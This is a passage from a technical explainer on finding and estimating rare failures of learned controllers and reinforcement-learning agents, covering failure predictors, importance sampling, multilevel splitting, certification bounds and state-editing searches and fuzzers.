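Researchers usually describe this trade-off in terms of *precision*, the share of flagged states that fail, and *recall*, the share of failing states that the predictor flags. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025), which uses a failure predictor of this kind, notes that high precision and high recall are hard to achieve at the same time, especially when safe examples outnumber failures by more than a million to one. Liu and Feng point out that most research on unbalanced data concerns images and ratios of around 100 to one, while in driving the ratio may be a million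 to one.

Current predictors perform poorly even when failures are much less rare. *DreamTest* reran the test states with the final agent, then measured average precision over all levels of recall.

| Task | Share of states that fail | Simple network trained on pass/fail labels | *DreamTest* predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 1.4% | 6% | 12% |
| Humanoid | 6.6% | 15% | 20% |
| Driving | 12.8% | 24% | 42% |

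On average, most of the flagged states are safe, even though failures in these tasks are more than a thousand times as common as falls were for the median humanoid robot in 2018.

These averages somewhat understate how well filtering works, because they cover the whole ranking and a filter uses only the top. The *DreamTest* ensemble ranked 3,000 random humanoid states, and about 21 of the top 50 produced new failures when run. The 2018 predictor was also far better at the top of its ranking than averages like these would suggest. But as failures get rarer, the tester has to rely on more extreme scores, where mistakes are hardest to detect in advance.

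### Too few failures to learn from

A better predictor needs more failures to learn from, and these become scarcer as the failure rate falls. A neural network learns by computing an adjustment from each example in a sample and applying the average. When one example in a million concerns a failure, that average is mostly noise. Liu and Feng show that, under a simplifying assumption, its variance is at least a million times what it would be with only the informative examples.

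The obvious remedy is to train only on those examples, but they are hard to identify. Liu and Feng argue that the data must include near misses, where the car avoided a crash, as well as crashes. *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (2024) proposes training in several stages, with rare events making up a growing share of the data at each stage. This should help a network learn more from the recorded failures, but rebalancing alone can't supply a kind of failure that the record lacks.

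### When strong agents fail differently

The continuation approach is also limited, because it gets its failures from weaker agents. Under the simple formula g(x) · h(agent), the ratio of the most dangerous state's failure probability to the average state's is the same for every agent.

Suppose the weak agent fails in one run out of 200. It can't fail more than 100% of the time from any state, so no state is more than 200 times as dangerous for it as the average. The same must then be true of the strong agent. If the strong agent fails once in a billion runs, choosing states can reduce the number of runs needed per failure by a factor of 200 at most, to 5 million.

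Filtering can do better than the formula's estimate only if the strong agent's failures are concentrated in fewer states than the weak agent's were. But then many of the weak agent's failures come from states that the strong agent handles easily, and a predictor trained on them will raise false alarms. This conflict is likely to get worse as the gap between the two agents widens.

*Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers* (Vardhan and Sztipanovits, 2022) provides some evidence of the problem at moderate failure rates. It retested the 2018 method on a simulated car that learns to brake for an obstacle 100 metres ahead. When only the car's starting speed varied, random testing took an average of 10,738 runs per failure, compared with 6 using the predictor. In a harder version, the size and position of a patch of road with different friction also varied, and the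 averages rose to 22,252 and 36.

These savings are very large, but Vardhan and Sztipanovits also found that the predictor's quality varied widely depending on how the controller's training had gone. They think this happens because controllers don't improve steadily, so failures from earlier in training can become useless for predicting later ones. Limiting how much the controller could change at each update made little difference.

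Some newer methods correct the predictor during testing. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) starts from failures in a stand-in that is easier to test, such as a rougher simulator or a related controller. Some of these failures may occur only in the stand-in, so the method adjusts its predictions using a limited number of runs on the real target. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* trains its predictor on a substitute agent, then updates the predictor during the test.

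Corrections of this kind should work much better against false alarms than against missed failures. Running a high-scoring state shows at once whether it was a false alarm, but the tester rarely runs dangerous states with low scores. The tester could reserve some runs for low-scoring states, but at a failure rate of one in a billion, those runs would almost certainly find no failures.

### States that P almost never produces

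A filter also can't select a state that the tester never draws. The humanoid's pool has 60 million poses. If a dangerous pose isn't among them, raising n won't find it, and a billion draws would only score the same poses about 17 times each. A program that generates new states, such as random race tracks, has no fixed pool, but if a group of states has a total probability of one in a trillion, the tester will draw about a trillion states before seeing one.

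If P matches the conditions of deployment, a tester loses little by never finding such states, because they contribute almost nothing to p. But missing them matters a good deal if P is wrong, as the humanoid's pool could be if people sometimes shove the robot.

Rare failures also matter when someone chooses the states deliberately, because an attacker can start with a prompt that almost no ordinary user would write. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, but they acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model.

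### Where filtering is still the better choice

The 116 days of scoring is the least serious of these obstacles. Each state can be scored independently, so a thousand processors could finish in under three hours. Simpler predictors also need far less computation than an ensemble that predicts whole runs. The 2018 driving predictor needs only about 3,500 multiplications per state, so generating the race tracks may well take longer than scoring them.

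*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* favors search over random draws because generating a large set of candidates takes a lot of computation. That is a fair objection on a single workstation, but it weakens as computing gets cheaper. False alarms remain a problem because extra processors don't change the predictor's error rate.

None of this is much of a problem for moderately rare failures. If one state in 100,000 leads to failure, a perfect filter with batches of 10,000 states needs 10 runs to find one, and a filter that finds failures at a third of that rate needs 30. At one in a million, the weaker filter needs about 300 runs, which is still easy in a simulator and perhaps possible on a robot.

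Filtering's main weakness also gives it an advantage. Uesato and colleagues deliberately kept their search within P, so every failure it found began from a state that P can produce. Jones and colleagues warn that methods that optimise for a behaviour can instead find examples too rare ever to occur in practice.

Because filtering can draw only a limited number of poses, a failure it finds is unlikely to involve an extremely rare one. A search that takes 33 runs with batches of 10,000 draws 330,000 poses. If a certain kind of pose has a probability of one in a billion under P, the chance of drawing at least one is only about 0.03%. A tester who finds a fall this way therefore has good reason to think that the robot could end up in that pose.

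## How does importance sampling estimate a failure rate from few runs?

A filtered search finds falls quickly, but it can't measure how often the humanoid falls, because it runs only the most dangerous poses it can find. About 3% of the runs in the filtered search ended in a fall, compared with 1 in 110,000 from random poses. *Importance sampling* also favours dangerous poses, but it reduces the weight of each fall according to how much more often the tester tried that kind of pose than P would have produced it. It can then estimate p from far fewer runs than random testing needs.

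### The estimator and its weights

The tester replaces P with a proposal distribution, Q, that produces dangerous poses more often. They draw n poses from Q, run the controller once from each, and calculate

estimate of p = (1/n) × sum of W(x) · c(x, Z), where W(x) = P(x)/Q(x)

W(x) is the importance weight. If Q produces a certain narrow stance 1,000 times as often as P does, a fall from that stance counts as one thousandth of a fall. A run without a fall counts as zero.

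With these weights the estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that it would average out to p if the tester repeated the whole test many times. A pose x turns up with probability Q(x) and then adds W(x) with probability f*(x), so one run adds on average

sum over x of Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · f*(x) = sum over x of P(x) · f*(x) = p

Q cancels out, so almost any proposal gives the right average. Q only has to be able to produce every pose that can occur under P and lead to a fall. If Q can't produce one of these poses, that pose drops out of the sum and the average is below p.

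### Which proposal is best?

Since every valid proposal averages p, the best one is the one whose estimates vary least. The outcome c is 0 or 1, so c² = c, and the average squared contribution of a run is

sum over x of P(x)² · f*(x)/Q(x)

Uesato and colleagues prove, using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that this sum is smallest when

Q(x) is proportional to P(x) · √f*(x)

It then equals (E[√f*(x)])², with the average taken over P.

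The square root matters because weighting poses by f*(x) itself, their chance of a fall, is no more precise than plain random testing if every pose has at least a tiny chance of a fall. Suppose Q is proportional to P(x) · f*(x)^α. The average squared contribution is then E[f*(x)^α] · E[f*(x)^(1−α)], which has the same value at α = 1 as at α = 0, where Q is plain random testing.

This happens because a tester who samples in proportion to f* rarely runs nearly safe poses, so when one of them produces a fall, the fall has a huge weight and the estimate jumps. The square root is halfway between the two extremes.

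If the outcome depends only on the initial state, f*(x) is always 0 or 1 and equals its own square root. The best proposal is then P restricted to the failing states. Every run fails and every weight is exactly p, so a single run gives p exactly. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, call this the zero-variance distribution. Nobody can use it directly, because calculating the weights requires knowing p, but many practical methods approximate it. If noise that the tester can't control also affects the outcome, even the best proposal leaves some variance.

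### A worked example

Suppose one pose in 10,000 is hard and makes the humanoid fall one time in ten, while no other pose ever does. Then p is 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that the tester has a way of drawing only hard poses, in the same proportions as under P. Each of them is now 10,000 times as common as before, so every weight is 1/10,000. In 900 runs the tester expects 90 falls, and the estimate is

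(90/900) × (1/10,000) = 1/100,000

Because the weights are all equal, the relative standard error is the same as for an ordinary failure rate of one in ten:

√((1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 900)) = 10%

Random testing needs 10 million runs for the same precision.

Suppose there is a second class of poses, perhaps with a twisted torso, which make up one pose in 100,000 and always cause a fall. The true p doubles to 2 in 100,000. If the proposal still draws only from the first class, the tester again sees about 90 falls in 900 runs and reports 1 in 100,000 with a 10% error. After 90,000 runs, the reported error would shrink to 1%, but the estimate would still be about half the true rate. The reported error is calculated from the spread of the test results, so it can't reflect a kind of failure that the test never produced.

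The best proposal divides the runs in proportion to P(x) · √f*(x):

| Class | Share of poses under P | Chance of a fall | Share × √chance | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.0000316 | 76% |
| Always falls | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 0.00001 | 24% |

With this split, 333 runs give a 10% error. Dividing the runs equally, since each class causes half of all falls, would take 450.

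Sampling the second class very rarely is almost as bad as leaving it out. Suppose the proposal samples it in one run in 10,000. The estimate is now unbiased, but 91% of tests with 900 runs will include no pose from that class and will give estimates of about half the true failure rate, with a small reported error. The other 9% will give estimates at least six times the true rate.

### Sampling with a learned predictor

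In practice the tester doesn't know f*, so Uesato and colleagues used their failure predictor f instead. Their estimator works as follows:

1. Draw a pose from P.
2. Accept it with probability √f(x). If it isn't accepted, draw another.
3. Run the controller once from the accepted pose. If it falls, add 1/√f(x) to a running total.
4. After all the runs, divide the total by their number, and multiply by the average of √f over a large separate sample of poses from P.

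This is *rejection sampling*, and the accepted poses follow a distribution proportional to P(x) · √f(x). The last step requires scoring many poses but not running them. The tester doesn't need a formula for P(x), because P(x) cancels out of the weights. That is essential for the humanoid, whose operating distribution is a pool of 60 million recorded poses.

As long as f is never zero, its errors affect the estimate's precision, but the estimate still averages p. Uesato and colleagues also let the tester replace the square root with another power, higher if f tends to overestimate the danger and lower if f tends to underestimate it.

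Every pose still comes from P, so this estimator has the same weakness as the filtered search. A random draw leads to a fall with probability E[√f(x) · f*(x)], which can't exceed p because √f(x) is at most 1, so the tester has to draw at least 1/p poses for each fall. In the example with two classes, even a perfect predictor would accept only one pose in 24,000, so the 333 runs would require 8 million draws. This is acceptable when drawing a pose takes little compute. But if the humanoid fell once in a billion runs, collecting 100 falls would take at least 100 billion draws, or about two and a half years on the hardware that scored poses in 0.8 milliseconds.

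### How many runs it saved

Uesato and colleagues measured how many runs each method needed for its estimate to fall within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time. They obtained the true rates from random tests of 5 million runs for driving and 20 million for the humanoid, then repeated each shorter evaluation many times.

For driving, importance sampling needed 750 runs and random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, importance sampling needed 15,000 runs and random testing needed 510,000. The 510,000 figure is about what theory predicts. A controller that falls once in 110,000 runs will fall about five times in 510,000, and with fewer falls the count varies too much to estimate the rate even to within a factor of three.

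These 14-fold and 34-fold savings are much smaller than the 198-fold and 3,100-fold savings in the median searches for a single failure. A search can concentrate on the few poses with the highest scores, but an estimate has to include every kind of pose that contributes to p. The square root also reduces the differences in how often the sampler accepts each pose. If f scores an ordinary pose at 0.06% and a dangerous one at 50%, the sampler accepts the dangerous pose only about 29 times as often, so most of its runs may still go to ordinary poses.

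Uesato and colleagues take the results as evidence that their proposal covers all the important failures, because badly undersampling one kind would have made the weights, and therefore the estimates, vary widely. This is reasonable, but an estimator that missed half of all falls could still give estimates between p/3 and 3p most of the time. The researchers also repeated the comparison with narrower and wider intervals, and importance sampling did much better than random testing in each case.

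They acknowledge that if f underestimates the danger of some poses, a short test will often underestimate p. This is less likely with their predictor because it learned mostly from weaker agents, and so tends to overestimate the danger, and because the humanoid version gives high scores to unfamiliar poses. They also suggest running a random test alongside as a safeguard, and using its estimate if it finds at least several failures. At worst this doubles the number of runs. For a very reliable controller, however, the random test will probably find no failures and so provide no check.

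### Choosing the most reliable of 50 controllers

Developers often need to know which version of a system is safest, and a rough estimate for each may be enough. Uesato and colleagues tried this with the 50 versions of the humanoid controller they had saved during training. At each point in the evaluation, they selected the version with the lowest estimated failure rate so far.

After about 500,000 runs of random testing, more than it took to train the controller, 36 of the 50 versions had no recorded falls, so the developer would have had no basis for choosing among them. Spread evenly, that is 10,000 runs per version, and a version that falls on average once in 10,000 runs has a 37% chance of recording no falls.

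Importance sampling soon produced falls from the weaker versions and led to the choice of a version more than three times as reliable. The true advantage may be larger, because two versions never fell in the 160,000 reference runs and Uesato and colleagues counted each of them as failing once in 160,000.

### Moving the proposal in stages

The predictor uses weaker agents to learn where failures occur. Older methods use only the finished system and approach its failures through a series of easier targets. These older methods all need a robustness score, such as the shortest distance to another car during a run.

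The cross-entropy method, described earlier, adjusts a distribution such as a bell curve after each round of runs. Its target is the zero-variance distribution, and it measures the remaining gap by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

D = average, over failing states, of ln(P_fail(x)/Q(x))

P_fail is P restricted to the failing states. A failing state that the proposal Q almost never produces adds a large amount to D, so minimising D pushes Q towards covering the failing states.

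*Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* describes a variant that gives near misses partial credit. Its scoring gets stricter each round, but only as far as it can without making the sample weights too uneven. The early rounds also draw from a *heavy-tailed* distribution, which produces extreme states far more often than a bell curve does, and later rounds phase it out. On a test problem with four failure regions, the variant took an average of 3.3 rounds when failures were rarest, while two versions of the standard method took 7.5 and 11.7.

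*Multilevel splitting* breaks one small probability into several larger ones. Suppose a tester scores the humanoid's runs by how low its head dropped and sets five levels, the last of which is a fall. Then

p = P(reach level 1) × P(reach level 2, given level 1) × … × P(fall, given level 4)

If each of the five factors is 1 in 10, p is 1 in 100,000. The tester needs only enough runs at each level to estimate a probability of 1 in 10. With 4,500 runs per level, or 22,500 in total, the relative error of the product is about 10% if the runs are independent.

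Runs that have already reached a given level are hard to get. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes a version in which the simulator saves its complete state whenever a run reaches a new level, and the tester starts several new runs from that state with fresh randomness. An adaptive version sets the levels during the test, typically by keeping a fixed fraction of the runs, the ones that got furthest. *Subset simulation*, a closely related method, makes small random changes to states that reached a level and keeps the changed states that still reach it. In both methods, many later runs descend from the same few early ones, so they aren't fully independent and the true error is larger than 10%.

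Restarting partway through a run can help even when the humanoid's falls are diffuse and no choice of initial pose makes them more common. If the falls build up through several stumbles, a tester can copy the runs that have already stumbled and see which copies go on to fall. This won't help if a single sudden burst of motor noise causes the fall.

*Exponential tilting* moves the whole distribution towards the failures at once. It multiplies P(x) by an exponential function and rescales the result. For a bell curve, this only shifts the average, as *Analysis and Simulation of Extremes and Rare Events in Complex Systems* (2020) illustrates. Suppose that only the push varies, that it follows a standard bell curve centred on zero, and that the humanoid falls whenever the push exceeds 4. This happens about once in 32,000 runs. If the tester centres the proposal on 4, half of the runs end in a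 fall, and the tester needs about 450 runs to estimate the failure rate with a 10% error, compared with about 3.2 million for random testing.

For a threshold of 6, which a push exceeds about once in a billion runs, the tester needs about 690 runs. The number rises slowly because a growing share of the samples land where they contribute little to the estimate. In *Beyond exponential tilting*, Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) work out this growth for general problems and correct for it by fitting the proposal to the shape of the failure boundary. With their new proposal, the relative error shrinks as failures get rarer. They tested their methods on a simulated physical system with thousands of random inputs.

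However, tilting requires the tester to find the most likely failure, which usually takes gradients, meaning calculations of how the score would respond to small changes in the state. Li and colleagues also require a smooth failure boundary and a single most likely failure that outweighs all others. They note that this last condition is hard to check in high dimensions, and that tilting can do worse than random testing if it doesn't hold. *Importance Sampling for Minimization of Tail Risks* (2023) allows for several such failures, but warns that complex problems may have a great many.

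Splitting and tilting need a graded score for the same reason the cross-entropy method does. If every run so far has passed, splitting has no levels and tilting has no direction to move in. A tester with only pass/fail results could use the failure predictor's output as a score. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) does something similar in engineering, using a fast approximation of a slow simulator to choose the proposal. But a staged method that relies on the predictor's score will move towards whatever the predictor rates as dangerous, even where the predictor is wrong.

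### Estimates that miss a failure mode

Staged methods can settle on one kind of failure and never reach the others. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that the resulting estimate can be far too low and still look reliable.

Their proof covers cases such as a humanoid that also falls when someone pushes it backwards with a force of more than 3, so pushes above 4 or below −3 both make it fall. The true failure rate is about 1 in 720, almost entirely from backward pushes. A tester who has found only the forward falls centres the proposal on 4 and gets an estimate of about 1 in 32,000, which is 44 times too low. The chance that a draw from this proposal falls below −3 is about one in a trillion, so the tester won't see a backward fall in any realistic test. Here, 10,000 ordinary random runs would have revealed the mistake, with about 14 falls,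 but they would be no help if both kinds of fall were rare.

Arief and colleagues also tested the standard methods on a problem with two separate failure regions. The cross-entropy method with a single bell curve found only one of them. Its estimates were about 50% too low, yet the reported relative error was below 5% for most settings. Estimates from multilevel splitting were 30% to 40% too low. The cross-entropy method did well with two bell curves, but a tester would have to know in advance that two were enough.

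Repeating the whole test doesn't necessarily expose the problem. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* includes an example with three failure regions, one of which is easy to overlook. At the rarest setting, the standard method's estimates were off by 24% on average but varied by only 7% across 50 repetitions. Doubling the number of components from three to six increased the average error to 31%. Adding the heavy-tailed distribution and a way of removing unneeded components reduced the average error to 8%. The estimates then varied by 15%, so this method would seem less reliable if judged by variation alone.

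*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines subset simulation with several proposals that adapt separately. It found that two rival methods gave biased estimates. The bias tended to grow as failures got rarer and samples fewer, which is when testers most need importance sampling.

*Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) argues that in many problems a proposal can leave out some kinds of failure. That makes sense if those failures are so unlikely that they hardly affect p, but a tester who hasn't found a failure mode usually can't tell how likely it is.

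### Why weights collapse in high dimensions

A proposal can also fail by being slightly off in many coordinates at once. Suppose a state has d independent coordinates, each following a standard bell curve, and the proposal shifts every one by 0.5. The weight of a state is the product of d separate ratios, and its average square is e^(d/4). The number of draws divided by this figure is roughly the *effective sample size*, the number of ordinary draws to which the weighted ones are equivalent. With 10 coordinates, 1,000 weighted draws are equivalent to about 80 ordinary ones. With 100 coordinates, it takes about 72 billion weighted draws to match one ordinary draw.

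In practice, one draw ends up with nearly all the weight. *Importance Sampling* (2015) describes how the effective sample size falls to 1 as the number of dimensions grows, unless the number of draws grows exponentially with it. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test self-driving systems, reports that testers already use methods like subset simulation but see the large number of dimensions as a key limitation.

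The number of dimensions matters less if the proposal differs from P in only a few of them. Shifting one coordinate out of 4,000 gives the same weights as shifting the coordinate in a one-dimensional problem. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) builds proposals that concentrate on a few directions, while *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) uses a trained, reversible model to map the problem into a space where failures are easier to cover. Diffusion models can also serve as proposals. The sampler of Uesato and colleagues avoids the problem because its weights depend only on the single number f(x), however many joints the humanoid has. The weights can become extreme only if f gets very close to zero.

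Chatterjee and Diaconis show in *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) that importance sampling in general needs roughly e^D runs, where D is the divergence that the cross-entropy method minimises. For random testing, e^D is 1/p, as expected. Beh and colleagues refine this result into an exact condition for the estimate to converge on p as failures get rarer: the number of runs must be much larger than P_fail(x)/Q(x) for almost all failing states x. The condition fails if Q rarely samples a failure mode, because Q(x) is tiny there.

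Their formulas also show how many more runs are needed when the tester shifts the proposal in the wrong direction. In the example with a push above 4, a 30-degree error raises the number of runs about ninefold, even if the tester shifts the proposal by the best possible distance. For failures that occur once in a billion runs, the same error raises it more than a hundredfold.

Beh and colleagues also found that the cross-entropy method's target, the bell curve with the smallest D, is very narrow when failures are rare. It produces failures often, but the few that lie far from its centre have such large weights that the variance of the estimate is infinite. The researchers suspect that random testing may converge faster once it has enough runs to work at all. The infinite variance is a good reason to mix in a heavier-tailed distribution.

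### What a guarantee has to assume

A regulator will want an upper limit on the failure rate p that holds with a stated confidence after a fixed number of runs. The usual standard error can't provide one, because it is reliable only if the runs included every important failure.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive such a limit. They start with a set of initial states from which a controller should succeed, according to a simplified model, and use a more accurate simulator to bound the chance of failure within the set. They first learn roughly where the failures are. Then they draw a share a of the states from that region and the rest from P. Because at least 1 − a of the proposal is always P itself, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − a). This is called a *defensive mixture*. With probability at least 1 −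 β,

p ≤ estimate + √(2V · ln(2/β)/n) + 7 · ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1)(1 − a))

where V is the variance of the weighted results.

They tested it on a drone that had to stay within a range of heights. With a million runs and a one-in-a-million chance of error, the upper limit on the failure rate was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from random testing. The true rate was about 0.0137. They also tested a car that had to brake behind another. The simplified model assumed stronger brakes than the car really had, and the failures lay in a narrow band at the edge of the supposedly safe set. The limit again approached the true rate faster than with random testing.

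Both systems failed in about 1% of runs, but the method looks much less useful for rarer failures. At 95% confidence and with the drone's value of a = 0.15, the last term alone is about 10/n. Even if the estimate and its variance were zero, certifying a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 would take at least a million runs, while the rule of three requires only 300,000 random runs with no failures.

A better formula could narrow this gap, but without further assumptions it couldn't improve on the rule of three by much. A guarantee that allows for failures anywhere must hold even if they all lie outside the region that the tester has learned to suspect. In that case, only the draws from P, which are 85% of the total, can reach them. The tester then needs about 350,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure, slightly more than with random testing.

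Testers who want a guarantee from fewer runs therefore have to assume something about where failures can be. *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* (2026) gives an error limit that applies only if no draw lands where the weights become extreme. Under the paper's conditions, it is very likely that none will. Arief and colleagues assume that if a state fails, every state at least as extreme in all respects fails too, so each safe run rules out failures in all milder states. They use this to draw a boundary that contains every possible failure, then estimate the probability of the region inside it. This gives an upper limit on p that stays valid even if the boundary encloses far more than the actual failures.

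For a simulated car following another, they calculate that about 1,000 runs would be enough to check whether the crash rate is below 1 in 100 million. The same check by random testing would take 3.7 months of computing. Their assumption is plausible for the following car when the car ahead brakes harder and harder. It is probably wrong for the humanoid, which might fall with its feet too close together or too far apart but stand safely in between.

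## How can a search edit an initial state until the system fails?

A filter can find a failing state only if one turns up among its random draws, but a search can build one by editing an ordinary state. The search makes a small change, such as bending one of the humanoid's knees a little further. If the new pose is more dangerous, the search continues from there. If it is safer or invalid, the search goes back and tries another change. After enough steps, the humanoid may be in a pose that random sampling would hardly ever produce.

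For this to work, the tester needs some way of telling which of two safe states is closer to failure.

### Why the search needs a graded score

Suppose an initial state has twenty yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be yes or no, and the system fails only if all twenty are yes. With randomly chosen states, the system then fails on average once in 2^20, or 1,048,576, tries.

Now suppose each run also returns a score, the number of features that are yes. The tester starts from a random state and flips the features one at a time, keeping a flip if the score rises and undoing it if the score drops. No feature needs more than one trial flip, so the search reaches the failure within twenty trial flips. A search that picks a feature at random each time often repeats itself, but it still needs only about 59 trial flips on average if it starts with ten features wrong.

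This advantage disappears if a run returns only pass or fail. All 1,048,575 safe states return the same result, so moving from one to another gives no clue about where the failure is. The most the tester can do is avoid repeating states, which takes about 524,000 tries on average, half as many as random testing.

Even a crude score can greatly reduce the number of tries. Suppose it shows only whether the first ten features are all yes, and whether the last ten are. The tester can redraw the first ten until they are all yes, which takes 1,024 tries on average, and then do the same with the last ten. The total is about 2,000 tries instead of a million.

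The gap between filtering and editing widens quickly as failures get rarer. With sixty features, a random state fails about once in 10^18 tries. A filter with a perfect predictor would still have to score about that many states, which would take 29 million years at the speed of the 2018 humanoid search. An editing search with a full count needs at most sixty changes.

In real states, features interact and no score rises steadily all the way to the failure. But any search that constructs a failing state needs a score that rises for at least part of the way. The tester can get one from a failure predictor or by running the system.

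### Editing states with a failure predictor

In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Matteo Biagiola and Paolo Tonella turned the 2018 filter into a search that edits initial states. Their tool, Indago, learns a failure predictor f from the agent's training record, as Uesato and colleagues did. It then edits a state to raise the predicted risk of failure, and runs the agent only from the fully edited state.

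In one of their tasks, an agent has to park a car. The initial state gives the target spot (1 to 20), the spots that already hold parked cars, and the car's starting position and heading. The heading is a number from 0 to 1, covering a full turn. A run fails if the car hits another car or doesn't reach the target spot, facing the right way, before time runs out.

The simpler version of Indago is a *hill climber*:

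1. Start from a random state, or from one in which the agent failed during training.
2. Make several copies and change one parameter in each, keeping only valid changes. (A parked car can't occupy the target spot, for instance.)
3. Score the copies with f.
4. Move to the state with the highest score, or stay put if none of the copies beats the current one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until time runs out, then run the agent from the final state.

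Biagiola and Tonella allowed 5 seconds per state for parking and 30 seconds for a driving task.

An old failure can be a good place to start the search. Suppose an agent learning to park once failed with spot 20 as its target, a heading of 0 and six parked cars, including one in the neighbouring spot 19. By the end of training, the agent can handle this situation, but it may still be difficult, and turning the car to a heading of 0.5, so that it faces the opposite way, may be enough to make the agent fail again.

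The search can change a randomly chosen parameter, or it can use the predictor's gradient to find the parameter with the strongest effect on f and change it in the direction that raises f. For example, if the heading has the largest gradient and that gradient is positive, the search increases the car's heading angle. Because f is a neural network, its gradients are easy to compute. Indago doesn't need gradients of the agent or the simulator.

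The other version of Indago is a *genetic algorithm*, which edits a population of states. In each round it keeps the best states, picks pairs of high-scoring ones as parents, and sometimes swaps parts between them. For example, a new state might combine the target spot of one parent with the heading and parked cars of the other. The algorithm then changes the new states further and scores them. Swapping parts of two valid states can produce an invalid one, such as a state with a parked car in the target spot, so the algorithm has to check validity after every swap. It also replaces the worst states with old failures or random states, which keeps the population from becoming too uniform.

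Biagiola and Tonella built 100 states with each version and repeated this ten times. The other tasks were driving along a track and keeping a walking humanoid upright. The humanoid starts close to a standard standing pose, with small changes to 47 positions and speeds. In these two tasks, they ran each state ten times and counted it as a failure only if more than half of the runs failed.

| Search | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
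|---|---|---|---|
| **Hill climber** | | | |
| Random start, random changes | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Random start, gradient | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Old failure, random changes | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Old failure, gradient | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| **Genetic algorithm** | | | |
| Random start, random changes | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Random start, gradient | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Old failures, random changes | 11 | 2 | 22 |
| Old failures, gradient | 27 | 4 | 42 |

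The figures are average numbers of failing states per 100. In parking and driving, adding either the gradient or the old failures alone had little effect on the hill climber, but adding both more than tripled the number of failures it found. I suspect this is because f is most accurate near the failures it was trained on, so its gradient is more reliable there. From random starts, the gradient slightly reduced the number of driving failures found.

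### Learning from near misses

Biagiola and Tonella also trained agents in easier settings, such as a car park with no parked cars. After they discarded the early part of the training record, only 17 failures remained for parking and 13 for driving.

For these agents, a regressor that predicts how close a run will come to failure replaced the pass/fail classifier. For driving, it predicted how far the car would stray from the centre of the track. For the humanoid, it predicted how near the robot's height would come to the limits that count as a fall. Every successful run then provides useful training data, because some come much closer to failure than others.

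When the hill climber used random starts and gradient-guided changes, it found 12 humanoid failures and 10 driving failures per 100 states with the regressor, compared with 3 of each with the classifier. For parking, it found 3 with either. The parking regressor predicted how long the agent would take to park, but Biagiola and Tonella point out that a long run may only mean that the car started far from its spot. The tester has to know the task well to choose a better score.

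### Running the real system at every step

A tester can also run the system after each edit instead of using a predictor. *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* (Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, 2018) did this with agents that had to find a goal in a three-dimensional maze from a first-person view. The agents matched human performance on average. The researchers started from ordinary generated mazes and edited the layout, using the agent's performance to guide the search.

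According to *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), random sampling almost never produced a maze with a high failure probability. The researchers did find mazes in which the agents failed to reach the goal, including some that were surprisingly simple. These mazes stayed hard after the researchers removed many of the walls, so the failures can't have depended on the whole complicated layout.

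Ruderman and colleagues also found that the failures carried over to other agents, even ones with significantly different architectures. A tester may therefore be able to construct states with a system that takes little compute to run and then try them on one that takes more.

A search that runs the real system can't be misled by a predictor's mistakes, but it needs many more runs. A single run is also weak evidence when the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails from the same state. The tester needs about 150 runs per maze to distinguish a 30% failure rate from a 20% one. A search that compares ten edits in each of twenty rounds would then take 30,000 runs. A graded result, such as the time taken to reach the goal, can reduce this number. The tester also has to rerun the final maze, because a search that always keeps the worst result will sometimes keep a maze where the agent did badly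 by chance.

Biagiola and Tonella think running the agent at every step takes too long for anything more complex than mazes. That is probably too pessimistic for fast simulators, but it's fair for a physical robot.

*Fuzzers* take the same approach with a large pool of states. Fuzzing began as a way to test ordinary software by feeding it altered inputs. A fuzzer for trained agents repeatedly picks a state from the pool, alters it and runs the agent. MDPFuzz, for example, is more likely to pick states that led to a low reward, the score the agent was trained to maximise, or to runs that passed through unfamiliar situations. CureFuzz, a later fuzzer, puts more weight on novelty.

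### When the reward is a poor guide

Fuzzers that follow the reward assume that it drops as the agent gets closer to failing. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) tested this assumption with four agents that failed in 56 to 226 of 100,000 random runs.

They compared the fuzzers with their own method, Prior Random Testing (PRT), which doesn't use the reward and never edits a state. PRT puts each new test in the largest gap left by the earlier ones. Suppose the state is a single number from 0 to 1, and 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 have already been tested. PRT next tries a value at or near 1, because 1 is 0.3 away from the nearest test, while 0.5, the midpoint between 0.3 and 0.7, is only 0.2 away. For states with several numbers, PRT starts with the number that has the largest gap, picks a value for it, sets aside all earlier tests that aren't close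 to that value, and repeats this for the remaining numbers.

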